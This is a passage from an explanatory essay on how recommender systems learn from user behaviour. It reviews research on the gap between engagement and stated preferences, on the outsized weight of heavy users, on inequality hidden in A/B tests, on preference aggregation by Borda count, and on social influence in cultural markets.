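| Reader's own anger | 0.31 | 0.41 | +0.27 |
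| Reader's own happiness | 0.94 | 1.03 | +0.12 |
| Posts hostile to the author's political opponents (out-group animosity) | 8.5% | 11.6% | +0.24 |
| Wish to see such posts, all posts | 0.51 | 0.53 | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such posts, political posts only | 0.52 | 0.47 | −0.18 |

The last column expresses each effect in standard deviations (SD), based on how much participants' averages varied in the chronological feed. The effect on anger is the largest, although even in the ranked feed the average author seemed only about halfway between "not at all" and "slightly" angry. Among political posts, authors' anger rose by 0.75 SD. The two feeds contained about the same number of political posts, so the algorithm was picking angrier ones.

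Readers' wishes changed much less. Over all posts, the ranked feed did better by about as much as if one post in fifty had gone from "indifferent" to "yes". On political posts it did worse, as if one in twenty had gone from "yes" to "indifferent". Twitter's internal A/B tests had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. Judged only by time spent, ranking would have seemed a clear improvement, but readers' answers support a slight one overall and a decline on political posts.

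The survey took about half an hour, long enough for people to tire and answer carelessly. Milli and colleagues discarded responses that failed attention checks, about 15% of those completed. Because the posts came in random order, any remaining carelessness should have affected both feeds alike. That wouldn't create a gap between them and, if anything, would make the measured gap smaller than the real one.

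The choice of baseline is a more serious problem. A chronological feed favours accounts that post often, and in this study news outlets dominated it, so beating it by 0.06 SD isn't much of an achievement. The algorithm had also shaped that feed indirectly, since people tend to follow accounts they first see in the ranked feed. Participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. X has since replaced its ranking system, so these figures describe Twitter as it was in 2023.

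### Feeds built from people's answers

Milli and colleagues used the same ratings to build a third feed for each person. It contained the ten highest-scoring posts of the roughly eighteen different ones the person had rated, with ties broken at random. Compared with the engagement feed, it contained less anger, sadness, anxiety and hostility, and weaker partisanship. But hostility fell mainly because posts from the other side disappeared. A left-leaning reader's feed, for example, lost conservatives' attacks on the left but kept about as many of the left's attacks on conservatives. The new feed also didn't clearly differ from the engagement feed in how it made people feel about either side.

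This confirms that people's stated wishes differ from what the algorithm served them, but it counts against the hope that asking people what they want will make feeds less divisive. The small pool of posts makes both conclusions tentative. An average score of about 0.5 means that at least half of the posts, or about nine out of eighteen, got a "yes". The third feed was therefore little more than the posts each reader had accepted, with many of the ties broken at random. When the researchers broke ties in favour of posts without hostility, hostile content fell sharply and readers did not see more posts from their own side. Engagement ranking had also supplied about half of the pool, so the pool may have contained few polite posts from political opponents.

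In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), people chose values instead of rating posts. A language model labelled how strongly each post expressed each value, and software re-ranked each person's feed accordingly. The new order was uncorrelated with the engagement feed's order, and it moved up posts concerned with the welfare of others. Engagement ranking is therefore no guide to these values, but the result does not show that it works against them. A list of values may also not cover everything people want from a feed, such as jokes or news of a friend.

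Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, gave young American adults two tasks. Participants first had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same types, according to how much of each type they wanted in an ideal news feed. They engaged with low-quality sources, such as conspiracy pages, about as much as with high-quality ones, but gave the high-quality ones significantly more coins.

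Kim and colleagues' study can't show how common the gap is. The final sample was only 20 people, and the researchers excluded anyone without a gap because they wanted to study how people explain it. They excluded only four people for this reason while 34 others qualified, but this doesn't show that nearly everyone has a gap, because it was easy to qualify. A person needed only to engage with a low-quality post of a type to which they had given one coin or none, and an even split would have given each type only 1.25 coins.

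In interviews, the 20 participants arranged posts from a pool of fifteen into a feed for a fictional person, such as a young conservative. Their feeds resembled a ranking by total engagement less than randomly ordered feeds did. They put trustworthy sources near the top, and the mix of political views was about as broad as in the engagement ranking, unlike in the third feed on Twitter. This difference probably arose because they were deciding what a good feed for someone else should contain, whereas Milli's participants reported what they themselves wanted to see. Kim and colleagues used fictional readers so that participants would worry less about looking good, but choosing someone else's news may also make people more high-minded than they are about their own.

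### Quick choices and considered ones

One explanation for the gap is that people act on platforms before they have thought. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, tested this with a bias that many people would disown, the tendency to favour their own group. They asked 981 people to choose four films from a list in which a stranger recommended each film. They randomly assigned the strangers names that signal race and gender, so the quality of the films couldn't explain a preference for some names over others. Some participants had fifteen minutes and were told this was plenty. The rest had five minutes and a clock counting down in milliseconds.

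Without time pressure, people were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the person recommending it belonged to their own group. Under time pressure, the difference was 3.1 points. The researchers then trained one recommender system on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones. The system trained on hurried choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places above the others, compared with about one place for the other system.

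A second experiment, with 753 white men, did not reproduce the pattern in people's choices. The own-group advantage was 0.8 points without pressure and 0.5 with it, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. The two recommenders still differed in the expected direction, with own-group advantages of 3.3 and 1.9 places. Agan and colleagues take this as a sign that an algorithm can reveal a faint human bias. It could also reveal a chance pattern in the training data, so the evidence that haste increases the bias comes mostly from the first experiment.

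They then compared two algorithms on Facebook. News Feed learns from how people scroll and react, while People You May Know, which suggests new friends, learns from decisions that users report making more carefully. In video interviews, 662 American users rated the personal posts among the first 60 items in their News Feed, from 1 for "can skip" to 7 for "definitely want to see". Among posts that a user rated equally, News Feed placed those by people of the user's own race an average of 1.19 places higher. The researchers found no such difference in friend suggestions among 436 users, and could rule out one larger than about 0.19 places. The same News Feed comparison by religion, among 200 users in India, found a difference of 1.11 places.

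A difference of one place in 60 is small, but it looks larger at the top of the feed. For 104 of the American users, the researchers also recorded the last ten posts each had reacted to or commented on:

| Ten posts per user | Share by people of the user's own race |
|---|---|
| Rated highest by the user | 44.7% |
| First in News Feed | 50.5% |
| Most recent reactions and comments | 59.9% |

If the ratings are honest, News Feed was closer to what these users wanted than their own behaviour was.

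Participants may not have rated posts honestly, because with an interviewer watching they might overrate posts by friends of another race. Agan and colleagues answer that participants didn't know what the study was about. None of the 50 they asked at the end mentioned race, and anyone trying to appear unbiased would have had to keep a running tally over dozens of posts. They also argue that dishonesty would have affected the friend suggestions, but this is weaker because they asked how familiar each suggested person was, which few people have a reason to lie about. The ratings may also fail to capture how close a friend is. A user might give two posts the same score even though News Feed reasonably puts the closer friend's post first. The pattern remained when the researchers set family members apart, but that doesn't account for close friends who aren't relatives.

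### What happens when toxic posts disappear

Researchers can also remove one kind of content and watch what people do without it. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues recruited 742 people to install a browser extension. For a randomly chosen group, the extension hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Text counted as toxic if it was rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. The extension hid about 7% of the posts, comments and replies that would have appeared.

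People who saw less toxic content used the platforms less. An index that combined time spent, posts, reactions, advertising views and similar measures fell by 0.054 standard deviations. These users spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, a 9.2% drop, and saw 27% fewer advertisements there. They spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, mostly other social media such as Reddit. On a revealed-preference reading, hiding the toxic posts took away something they wanted.

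To test that reading, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran a survey experiment with another 4,120 people. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points, or 18%, more likely to open the comments, although doing so earned them nothing and took up their time. The researchers also asked how much money participants would want to read similar posts in a later task. There was suggestive evidence that participants wanted more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one. They wanted no more for a post with swearing than for a cleaner version, and they found the post with swearing more entertaining. The gap between clicking and wanting may therefore exist for hateful posts but not for profane ones, and a filter that treats both as "toxic" would remove some posts that people enjoy.

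Rafael Jiménez-Durán, one of the researchers, warns in ProMarket against using changes in engagement as a proxy for changes in welfare. He also reports that the platforms' algorithms did not adapt to the extension and kept selecting equally toxic posts throughout the six weeks for users who no longer saw most of them. Those users spent part of their time on phones, where the extension didn't work, so the algorithms may still have been receiving reactions to toxic posts.

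The extension did not change what participants wrote, but their posts and comments became about 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter. Some of the benefit therefore went to other users, whose wishes the experiment did not measure.

### How much time people would take back

People can want to see each post and still wish they had seen fewer overall. In the 2020 experiment described earlier, Allcott and colleagues asked participants how much they would ideally have used their phones over the previous three weeks. About 42% wanted no change, and about 40% would have cut their use by more than a fifth.

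The researchers also gave a random group a way to act on such wishes, an optional phone feature that let them set a daily limit for each app. Limits took effect the next day, and the phone blocked an app once it reached its limit. Of the group, 89% used the feature. Over twelve weeks, the group's social media use was 22 minutes a day (16%) lower than the control group's, and the effect did not fade. They were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks.

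These people followed through, unlike the workers who planned to save more and almost never did. This may be partly because they had help. Allcott and colleagues guided them in setting limits to match the use they had called ideal, and expect that the feature would have achieved less without this guidance.

The estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of use comes to 48 minutes a day, more than twice the reduction from the limits. The limits show how much people cut when they had a tool they could set loosely or ignore, while the estimate comes from a model of what they would do with no self-control problems. The estimate also varies widely between participants, from less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of them to more than 100 minutes for 13%.

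If much of this time were bad for people, they should feel better when they use less. They do, but only a little:

| What people did | Change in overall well-being |
|---|---|
| Accepted payment to use social media less | +0.09 SD |
| Received the feature for setting limits | +0.04 SD (not statistically significant) |
| Left Facebook for four weeks | +0.09 SD |
| Left Facebook or Instagram for five additional weeks | About +0.05 SD |

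The last two rows come from separate experiments in which people deactivated their accounts. Allcott and colleagues estimate that 0.09 SD is roughly 25% to 40% of the effect of psychological interventions such as self-help and individual therapy. In their own experiment, the improvement came mainly from better concentration, with no significant change in happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety. Participants also knew they were using social media less and may have expected to feel better.

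A small average benefit from leaving doesn't mean that people wanted to spend all the time they did. Someone who deactivates an account loses messages from friends as well as the hour of scrolling they regret, so the loss partly cancels out the gain. The researchers' dollar estimates also suggest that people can overuse a platform and still benefit from it overall. They estimate that overuse costs American social media users about $20 billion a year, whereas estimates of the benefit that a single platform brings to its American users run from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year. These figures depend on simplifying assumptions.

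### Where behaviour seems a better guide

The retail experiment in *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, by Donnelly and colleagues, is among the best evidence for learning from behaviour. Shoppers who saw personalised rankings searched more and bought more than those who saw a list of bestsellers. The estimated gain in consumer surplus (what the goods are worth to buyers minus what they pay) was substantial, even though the retailer's algorithm gave some weight to profit.

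That gain was calculated from choices, so it can't show whether choices and wishes differ. Relying on choices is more reasonable for shopping than for a social media feed, for the same reasons that receipts are better evidence than viewing logs. Still, nobody in this experiment asked the shoppers a month later whether they were glad of their purchases.

Netflix viewers pay nothing extra for each title, so they have less reason to stop and think. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, economists and Netflix staff fitted a model to the viewing of two million American users and calculated how engagement would change under other recommenders. It would fall by 4% with the kind of algorithm Netflix used about a decade earlier, by 12% with a list ranked by popularity, and by 16% with random recommendations.

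The researchers also examined why a Netflix user who is recommended a title is more likely to watch it than an average user who isn't. About 51% of the difference is because Netflix recommends titles to people who were already inclined to watch them. Another 42% is because a recommendation has a stronger effect on those people than on others. Only 7% comes from the effect that displaying a title would have on anyone. Viewers' choices therefore depend heavily on which title they see, and not just on its being displayed prominently.

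However, a recommendation can match a viewer well without being a good choice for them. A recommender that learned exactly which viewers can't resist prank videos would also get most of its extra viewing from accurate targeting. The researchers decline to make precise claims about the value of recommendations to users because their model doesn't distinguish the ways a recommendation might influence people. They do say that engagement and variety correlate strongly with long-term satisfaction and retention, but that correlation across users and titles could hold even if people regret many of the evenings they spend watching.

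### Short videos, teenagers and slow judgement

The gap between behaviour and stated wishes is clearest for political posts and for the total time spent by a minority of heavy users. It is probably also clear for hateful posts, though the evidence there is thinner. For typical posts on Twitter the gap was small, and readers slightly preferred what the algorithm chose. The results from Facebook suggest that the type of action matters as well as the type of content. Agan and colleagues surveyed 576 adults about social media, streaming and shopping services and found that people consider some actions much more carefully than others, even within one service. We might therefore expect a larger gap in a feed that learns from pauses than in one that learns from comments, but none of these studies compared two such feeds directly.

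Short-video feeds are the most important omission. None of these experiments measured the gap on TikTok, where swiping is nearly effortless and watch time matters a great deal. Allcott and colleagues' experiment with limits covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. It took place in 2020, before short videos had spread across most of them, so it doesn't show whether the gap has grown since. The participants were adults, with an average age of 34. The main effects were similar among those under 30, but teenagers, who are at the centre of the public debate, did not take part.

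The studies also provide little evidence about reflective preference. Milli's participants rated each post soon after reading it, and Kim's divided their coins among posts they had just seen. The limits people set on their phones are better evidence, because people lived with them for weeks and could change them. However, those limits applied to the time spent on each app, not to the content people saw.

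Some of these omissions have a practical cause. The Twitter audit and the toxic-content experiment both relied on browser extensions, which work on desktop websites but can't read what appears inside a phone app. To study Facebook, Agan and colleagues had interviewers watch shared screens and write down posts one at a time. A platform could link a survey answer to the exact video that prompted it and to everything the user did on the platform before and after, for millions of people.

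## Whose choices count when behaviour is pooled?

Even a platform that knew exactly what each user wanted would have to decide how to combine millions of people's preferences, because it fits one model to everyone's logs. Training adjusts the model's parameters slightly towards predicting each recorded action, so people who take more actions have more influence on the model.

Suppose a video platform has 100 users. Ninety light users watch 2 videos a day each, and ten heavy users watch 40 each. The light users supply 180 views and the heavy users 400, so if every view counts equally, a tenth of the users supply 69% of the training signal. If gaming videos are 60% of what heavy users watch and 10% of what light users watch, they make up 258 of the 580 views, or 44%.

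Personalisation limits how much heavy users distort other people's feeds. X's transformer takes the user's history as an input, so it can learn that people with her history don't watch gaming videos, and heavy users' choices then mainly affect recommendations for people like them. Dartmouth's *Subscriptions Drive Views of Extremist Videos on YouTube* (2023) describes a study in which a small group of users accounted for most viewing of "alternative" and extremist channels. These users subscribed to the channels and followed links to the videos, and the researchers concluded that recommendations did not drive the exposure.

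One user's choices affect what other users are shown when the model can't tell the users apart, or when the platform makes one decision for everyone, such as how much weight to give a reply.

### New users and popular items

A recommender knows nothing about a new user, so it has to borrow from other people's records. One simple method treats the pooled average as if it were a fixed number of the user's own views, say 20:

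estimated gaming share = (own gaming views + 20 × 0.44) / (own views + 20)

For someone who never watches gaming videos, the estimate starts at 44% and falls to 35% after 5 views and 7% after 100. A heavy user reaches 100 views in two and a half days, while a light user takes fifty days. Light users therefore spend the longest time getting recommendations based largely on heavy users' choices. Real models pool behaviour less explicitly, through parameters that all users share, but they have the same shortage of data.

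If each person counted equally, the estimate would start at 15%. One compromise, from *A Simple yet Effective Negative Sampling Plugin for Constructing Positive Sample Pairs* (2026), is to give a user with *n* recorded items a weight of 1/log(*an* + 1), where engineers choose the constant *a*. If *a* = 1 and the weight is applied to every view, the heavy users' share of the votes falls from 69% to 40%.

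Popular items have an advantage similar to that of heavy users. The recommender has plenty of data on an item that many people have seen, so it can recommend the item confidently, and each new recommendation produces more data. Researchers call the resulting tilt popularity bias. Lerman describes such loops as "rich-get-richer" processes, in which small early differences grow until a few items receive a disproportionate share of attention.

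Giving less weight to heavy users could make popularity bias worse. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025) proposes giving more weight to very active users with unusual tastes, and to interactions with niche items, since people may choose popular items simply because they see them more often. Suppose only three people watch videos about building lutes, and each watches twenty times as many videos overall as a light user. If each person counts equally, each of their views counts a twentieth as much as a light user's, and the model learns little about which lute videos belong together. A light user who would love those videos may never see them.

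### What an average leaves out

A/B tests usually count people instead of views, but this doesn't make everyone's interests count equally. Suppose a new design reduces daily watch time by one minute for 80% of users and increases it by ten minutes for the other 20%. The average change is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2 minutes. A company that judges designs by average watch time will ship this one, although 80% of users now watch less.

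Short tests also contain too many heavy users. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a website with 200 users, where half visit every day and the other half have a 50% chance of visiting on any given day. A one-day test includes about 150 people, two-thirds of them heavy users. Wang and colleagues show that the error in the measured effect is usually inversely proportional to the length of the test, so doubling the length only halves the error.

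In a simulated 14-day test, the usual estimate was about 7% too high on average. A correction based on recalculating the result with each day left out in turn removed nearly all the error. But it assumes that the change being tested doesn't affect how often people visit, so it wouldn't suit a test of retention.

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that an A/B test, however large, generally can't determine how many people a change has harmed, because nobody experiences both versions at once. If half of users click under each version, the change may have affected nobody, or it may have made half of the users start clicking and the other half stop.

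The test can still set limits. Count a user as harmed if she would have stayed with version A but leaves with version B. The harmed share can't exceed the share who stay with A or the share who leave with B, and it can't be smaller than any drop in the share who stay. Here is an invented example in which half of the users are new:

| Users | Stay with A | Stay with B | Harmed, at least | Harmed, at most |
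|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, taken together | 70% | 72% | 0% | 28% |
| New users | 50% | 46% | 4% | 50% |
| Established users | 90% | 98% | 0% | 2% |

Users as a whole seem to have gained, and perhaps nobody lost, but averaging the limits for the two groups shows that the change drove away between 2% and 26% of all users. The more a company knows about its users before the test, the narrower it can make this range.

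LinkedIn has tried to detect unequal effects routinely. Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness through Experimentation*, describe how the company calculated a measure of inequality, the Atkinson index, for every experiment it ran over about a year. Economists use the index to compare income distributions. It depends on a number ε, which expresses how much the person judging dislikes inequality. If *x* is each user's activity, the judge regards the actual distribution as just as good as one in which everyone has

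(average of *x*^(1−ε))^(1/(1−ε))

The index is the percentage by which this figure falls short of the ordinary average. If everyone in the 80/20 example began with 10 minutes a day, 80% of them now watch for 9 minutes and 20% for 20:

| ε | New design is as good as everyone having |
|---|---|
| 0 (indifferent to inequality) | 11.2 minutes |
| 0.5 | 10.9 minutes |
| 2 | 10.1 minutes |
| 3 | 9.8 minutes |

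Only a decision-maker with a strong dislike of inequality would reject the design. To find her ε, which measures that dislike, LinkedIn's researchers ask her to imagine a site where half of the users account for 95% of a million weekly sessions, and how many sessions she would give up to reduce that share to 70%. By the formula, someone who would accept a total as low as about 750,000 sessions has an ε of 0.5. The method makes this value judgement explicit, but the decision-maker still has to make it.

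Saint-Jacques and colleagues found that changes with no average effect often affected some users. LinkedIn cancelled one promotion because it increased inequality in engagement, even though it had seemed harmless on average. Improvements to the site's speed and reliability mostly helped the least active members, who may have slower devices and connections. Designers often hadn't intended the effects on inequality, good or bad.

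A lower index isn't always an improvement, though. It falls when light users gain, but also when heavy users lose, as may have happened when LinkedIn bundled notifications for its most active members. The index also compares distributions rather than following individuals, so it would stay the same if light and heavy users traded places.

### Is a minute worth the same to everyone?

Even if the company learned who had lost and who had gained, the figure of +1.2 minutes would measure an improvement in welfare only if a lost minute mattered as much as a gained one. If each lost minute matters *w* times as much as each gained minute, the total is 2 − 0.8*w*, which is negative when *w* exceeds 2.5. The weight *w* could easily be that high if the losers miss messages from friends and the winners watch ten more minutes of videos at midnight.

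People's choices don't reveal *w*. The utility function in Afriat's theorem ranks one shopper's bundles, and it would predict the same purchases if all its numbers were multiplied by ten. The choices of two shoppers therefore give two rankings, but no way to compare the size of one shopper's gain with the other's. Economists have argued about this at least since the 1930s, when Lionel Robbins maintained that we can't compare one person's satisfaction with another's by observation.

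Watch time doesn't avoid the problem, even though a minute is the same length for everyone. Watching takes the place of something else the person could be doing, and the value of that alternative (*W* in the two-selves model) may be close to zero for a patient in a waiting room and high for a nurse with twenty minutes between shifts. YouTube's "valued watchtime" counts only videos that viewers rate four or five stars in a survey. This separates better minutes from worse ones, but adding up the better minutes still requires assuming that one person's are worth as much as another's.

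There is a case for giving heavy users more weight. Recommendations affect someone who watches 40 videos a day twenty times as often as someone who watches 2, so the heavier user has more to gain from good ones. This argument is convincing to the extent that she is glad she watched those videos. But the 2020 experiment with phone limits suggested that self-control problems greatly increase some people's use, so some of the users whose choices count most may wish they had watched less.

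### Pooled comparisons and the Borda count

Some systems learn from comparisons instead of total minutes watched. A user who picks one of two videos has ranked it above the other. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what a single model learns when its comparisons come from people who differ in ways it can't observe. They were studying chatbots, which learn from people's choices between pairs of answers, but the mathematics applies to any set of options.

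The usual method gives each option a score *u* and assumes that people choose A over B with probability

*e*^*u*(A) / (*e*^*u*(A) + *e*^*u*(B))

Training fits the scores to the recorded choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, the scores rank the options by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by their average chance of beating the others.

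Suppose three out of five people rank a documentary first, a comedy second and a prank video last. The other two rank the comedy first, the prank second and the documentary last.

| | Beats documentary | Beats comedy | Beats prank | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Comedy | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Prank | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The comedy comes first, although three out of five people prefer the documentary. When fitted to these figures, the formula predicts a 58% chance that a person will choose the comedy over the documentary, but the true figure is 40%. The documentary would have won without the prank video, so an option that nobody ranks first has reversed the order of the other two. A reasonable defence of the result is that nobody ranks the comedy last.

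This rule also rewards people for misreporting their preferences. If the three documentary fans pretended to prefer the prank to the comedy, the comedy's average would fall to 40% and the documentary would win. On a feed, they could do this by ignoring comedies they would enjoy.

When there are only two options, the Borda count is majority rule, which can ignore how much the minority cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of the students have high incomes and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American subsidy for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose that 80% of the students have high incomes and each lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grant, while the other 20% each gain 20. Mentioning the grant then raises average utility by 3.2, but it loses the comparison by 80% to 20%.

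More data wouldn't help, because each comparison records which option won but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons. The Borda count in effect replaces each person's utility for an option with its position in that person's own ranking, so everyone's scale has the same bottom and top. This is one way to compare utilities between people, though engineers who use the method may not realise they have chosen it. It gives less weight to extreme preferences, which hurts the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

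Pooling does less harm when people disagree to a similar degree about every option. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, under fairly mild conditions, the fitted ranking then matches the ranking by average utility. People may disagree to nearly the same degree about every calculus tutorial, but probably not about every item in a feed that mixes cat photos with political posts.

The theorem applies only loosely to recommenders, because a user's history reveals some of the differences between people and because feeds don't present random pairs. It fits best where those differences stay hidden, as with new users or a family that shares an account.

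Siththaranjan and colleagues also suggest detecting hidden disagreement by estimating a range of scores for each option instead of a single one. They tested this on chatbot data in which some people had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. In one version of the method, differences between the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness judgements and 77% for the harm judgements, but only 53% for the two combined. A recommender could use a similar measure to flag posts that some people love and others hate.

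### Turning down the loudest accounts

Active people influence a feed by posting as well as by reacting. Iyer (2025) notes in *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media* that research often finds that a tiny minority of users produces the vast majority of political content while most people only watch. Hindman, Lubin and Davis found that superusers account for most interactions on Facebook, according to The Week's summary of their research, *How toxic superusers determine what everyone else sees on Facebook*. They took the most active 1% of a random sample of 30,000 users and found 219 people who had posted at least 25 public comments in two months. Of these, 68% had done at least one of several things such as spreading misinformation, reposting like spammers, making bigoted comments or wishing violence on perceived enemies. On a feed ranked by engagement,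 such people supply many of the posts and many of the reactions that decide which posts do well.

A field experiment on Bluesky, a social network that allows custom feeds, tested a feed that gives the most prolific accounts less influence. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes the study, which William Brady led. The researchers recruited 2,000 active American users who identified as Democrats or Republicans and randomly assigned each one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed the newest posts first. The third, which the researchers call "diversified extremity", moved down posts by the most prolific accounts. The team analysed about 20 million posts and surveyed participants every week.

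Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. It also led people to think their network was more hostile to the other party and made them worse at judging how acceptable others found toxic posts. The redesigned feed consistently contained less toxic and outraged content than the engagement feed. After the election, its users reported enjoying Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did.

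The engagement feed did not significantly change what participants posted, liked or shared. According to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), published by Northwestern's business school, hardly anyone in the study engaged with the toxic or the moral and emotional posts. We would expect this if a few very active people's reactions decided what everyone saw. It also means an A/B test on likes and shares might have found little difference between feeds that gave people quite different impressions of their political opponents.

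It is less clear how much of the improvement came from reducing the influence of prolific accounts. Northwestern says the redesigned feed also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. But Kellogg Insight says the algorithm did not moderate content and "merely turned down the volume" on accounts that engagement ranking usually amplifies. If Northwestern's description is right, content filtering could explain much of the drop in toxicity. The experiment also lasted only two months, on a network whose users lean left. Still, it is good evidence that a feed can give prolific accounts less influence without making people enjoy it less.

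### Equal weights, distributions and separate models

The Bluesky feed changed how much each poster counts. A platform can also change how much each viewer counts, by giving everyone the same total weight in training. YouTube did this a decade ago. Covington, Adams and Sargin reported that they generated a fixed number of training examples per user so that a small group of very active people wouldn't dominate. They found that this improved results in live tests. Equal weighting can help a company by its own measures, probably because it improves recommendations for the many people who watch little.

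Weighting users equally wastes data. In the example with 100 users, each light user's view would get a weight of 1/2 and each heavy user's view 1/40. The 580 views would then give only about as much information as 221 equally weighted ones, according to a standard formula for the effective size of a weighted sample, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*². The formula overstates the loss somewhat, since forty views by one person give less information about the population than forty views by forty people. Equal weighting also makes fake accounts more valuable, because a person with ten accounts gets ten times the weight.

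A company could count people equally in A/B tests too, by counting the users who seem to gain instead of adding up their gains. It would then reject the design that makes 80% of users lose a minute each. But it would also reject one that makes 80% of users lose a second each and saves the rest an hour, so majority rule is no safer than the average as a general policy.

Reporting the whole distribution avoids choosing a single rule, and the company already has most of the data. The work mainly takes people's time. At LinkedIn, a team selected the experiments with the largest effects on inequality each month and met the people who had run them. Checking many groups also produces false alarms. If a change affects nobody and analysts compare 100 separate groups at the usual 5% threshold, they should expect about five apparent effects. Once analysts have found real winners and losers, someone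 still has to decide whether the gains justify the losses.

The company could sometimes avoid that decision by giving different people different versions. In the retention example, new users could keep version A while established users get version B. Overall retention would be 74%, higher than with either version alone, but by Kallus's formula, up to 24% of users might still leave who would have stayed with the other version.

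Fitting separate models to light and heavy users takes this further. Heavy users would no longer influence what light users see, but the light users' model would have only 180 of the 580 daily views to learn from, and the platform would have to guess which model suits a newcomer. Heavy users might fare worse if many of them wish they watched less, because their model would learn only from people who watch 40 videos a day, without lighter viewers' choices to moderate its recommendations.

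## What if each person's choice depends on everyone else's?

A platform treats each user's behaviour as separate evidence, whether it counts views or people. But people look at what others have chosen before they choose, and they join platforms because their friends have. What they enjoy can also hurt someone else. The combined data can therefore mislead even after a platform has corrected for the extra weight of heavy users, and even if every user knows what she wants and acts on it.

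### The same songs in eight worlds

Hit songs are many times as successful as average ones, yet experts regularly fail to predict which songs will be hits. To find out why, Salganik, Dodds and Watts ran the same music market several times in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). Their website, the Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands. Across two experiments, 14,341 people visited it, most of them from a website for teenagers. Visitors picked songs to hear, rated them and could download them. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the others among eight "worlds", each starting with zero downloads, in which visitors also saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

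Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among the visitors who saw no counts, and the hits differed from world to world. Salganik and colleagues measured this variation as the average gap in a song's share of downloads between two worlds. If the choices of the visitors who saw no counts show how good each song is, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in random order. In the second, the site sorted them by downloads, as a popularity-ranked feed would, and both the inequality and the variation between worlds increased.

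A simple model shows how this can happen without anyone choosing badly. Two equally good songs start with one download each. Each visitor has time for one song, picks it with a probability equal to its share of downloads so far, likes it and downloads it. After many visitors, the first song's share is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, so in four worlds out of ten, one of the songs ends up with more than 80% of the downloads. An analyst who saw only one such world would have thousands of downloads suggesting that people strongly prefer one song, even though nobody prefers either.

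Real songs differ in quality, which limits how far this can go. Salganik and Watts later inverted the true popularity of the songs for some of 12,207 new participants. According to *Leading the Herd astray*, the false popularity of most songs became real over time. The best songs eventually recovered, as Epstein, Groh and colleagues (2021) report in *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends*, but people downloaded fewer songs overall. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes a similar test by Muchnik and colleagues on more than 100,000 comments on a site like Reddit. Comments that began with one artificial upvote attracted more real upvotes. Those that began with an artificial downvote attracted more downvotes, but readers offset these with extra upvotes.

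### Listening and downloading

Later work on the Music Lab data suggests a partial remedy. In *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (2012), Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues found that other people's choices affected which songs participants listened to, but not whether they then downloaded them. Suppose 1,000 people try a famous song and 200 download it, while 100 try an obscure one and 40 download it. The famous song has five times the downloads, but people who tried the obscure one were twice as likely to download it. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) shows in a mathematical model that if a site ranks songs by quality instead of popularity, social influence makes good songs more successful and the market becomes predictable.

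This remedy suits songs better than feeds. A listener hears a song after deciding to try it, whereas someone scrolling sees a picture and its like count at the same time. The few people who try an obscure song may also be the ones most likely to enjoy it, so its 40% might not hold for a wider audience.

Epstein and colleagues repeated the experiment with pictures of imaginary animals that an AI system made by blending real species. More than 10,000 people used their site, which had sixteen separate worlds. Showing vote counts again produced a few unpredictable winners, but it also led some worlds to develop distinctive local tastes. The winning animals were more varied as a result, so social influence doesn't always make culture more uniform. In an earlier experiment they review, by Hogg and Lerman, an item's position on the page mattered twice as much as information about other people's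 choices. Another experiment found no social influence at all, but it offered only ten songs, few enough for everyone to try them all. Nobody can try all of the millions of videos on a video platform, and the platform's recommender decides the position of each one.

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) used the same design but replaced the visitors with language-model agents, which recommended songs one after another in seventeen worlds for each model. As the title indicates, the agents herded too.

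### Paying for everyone to leave

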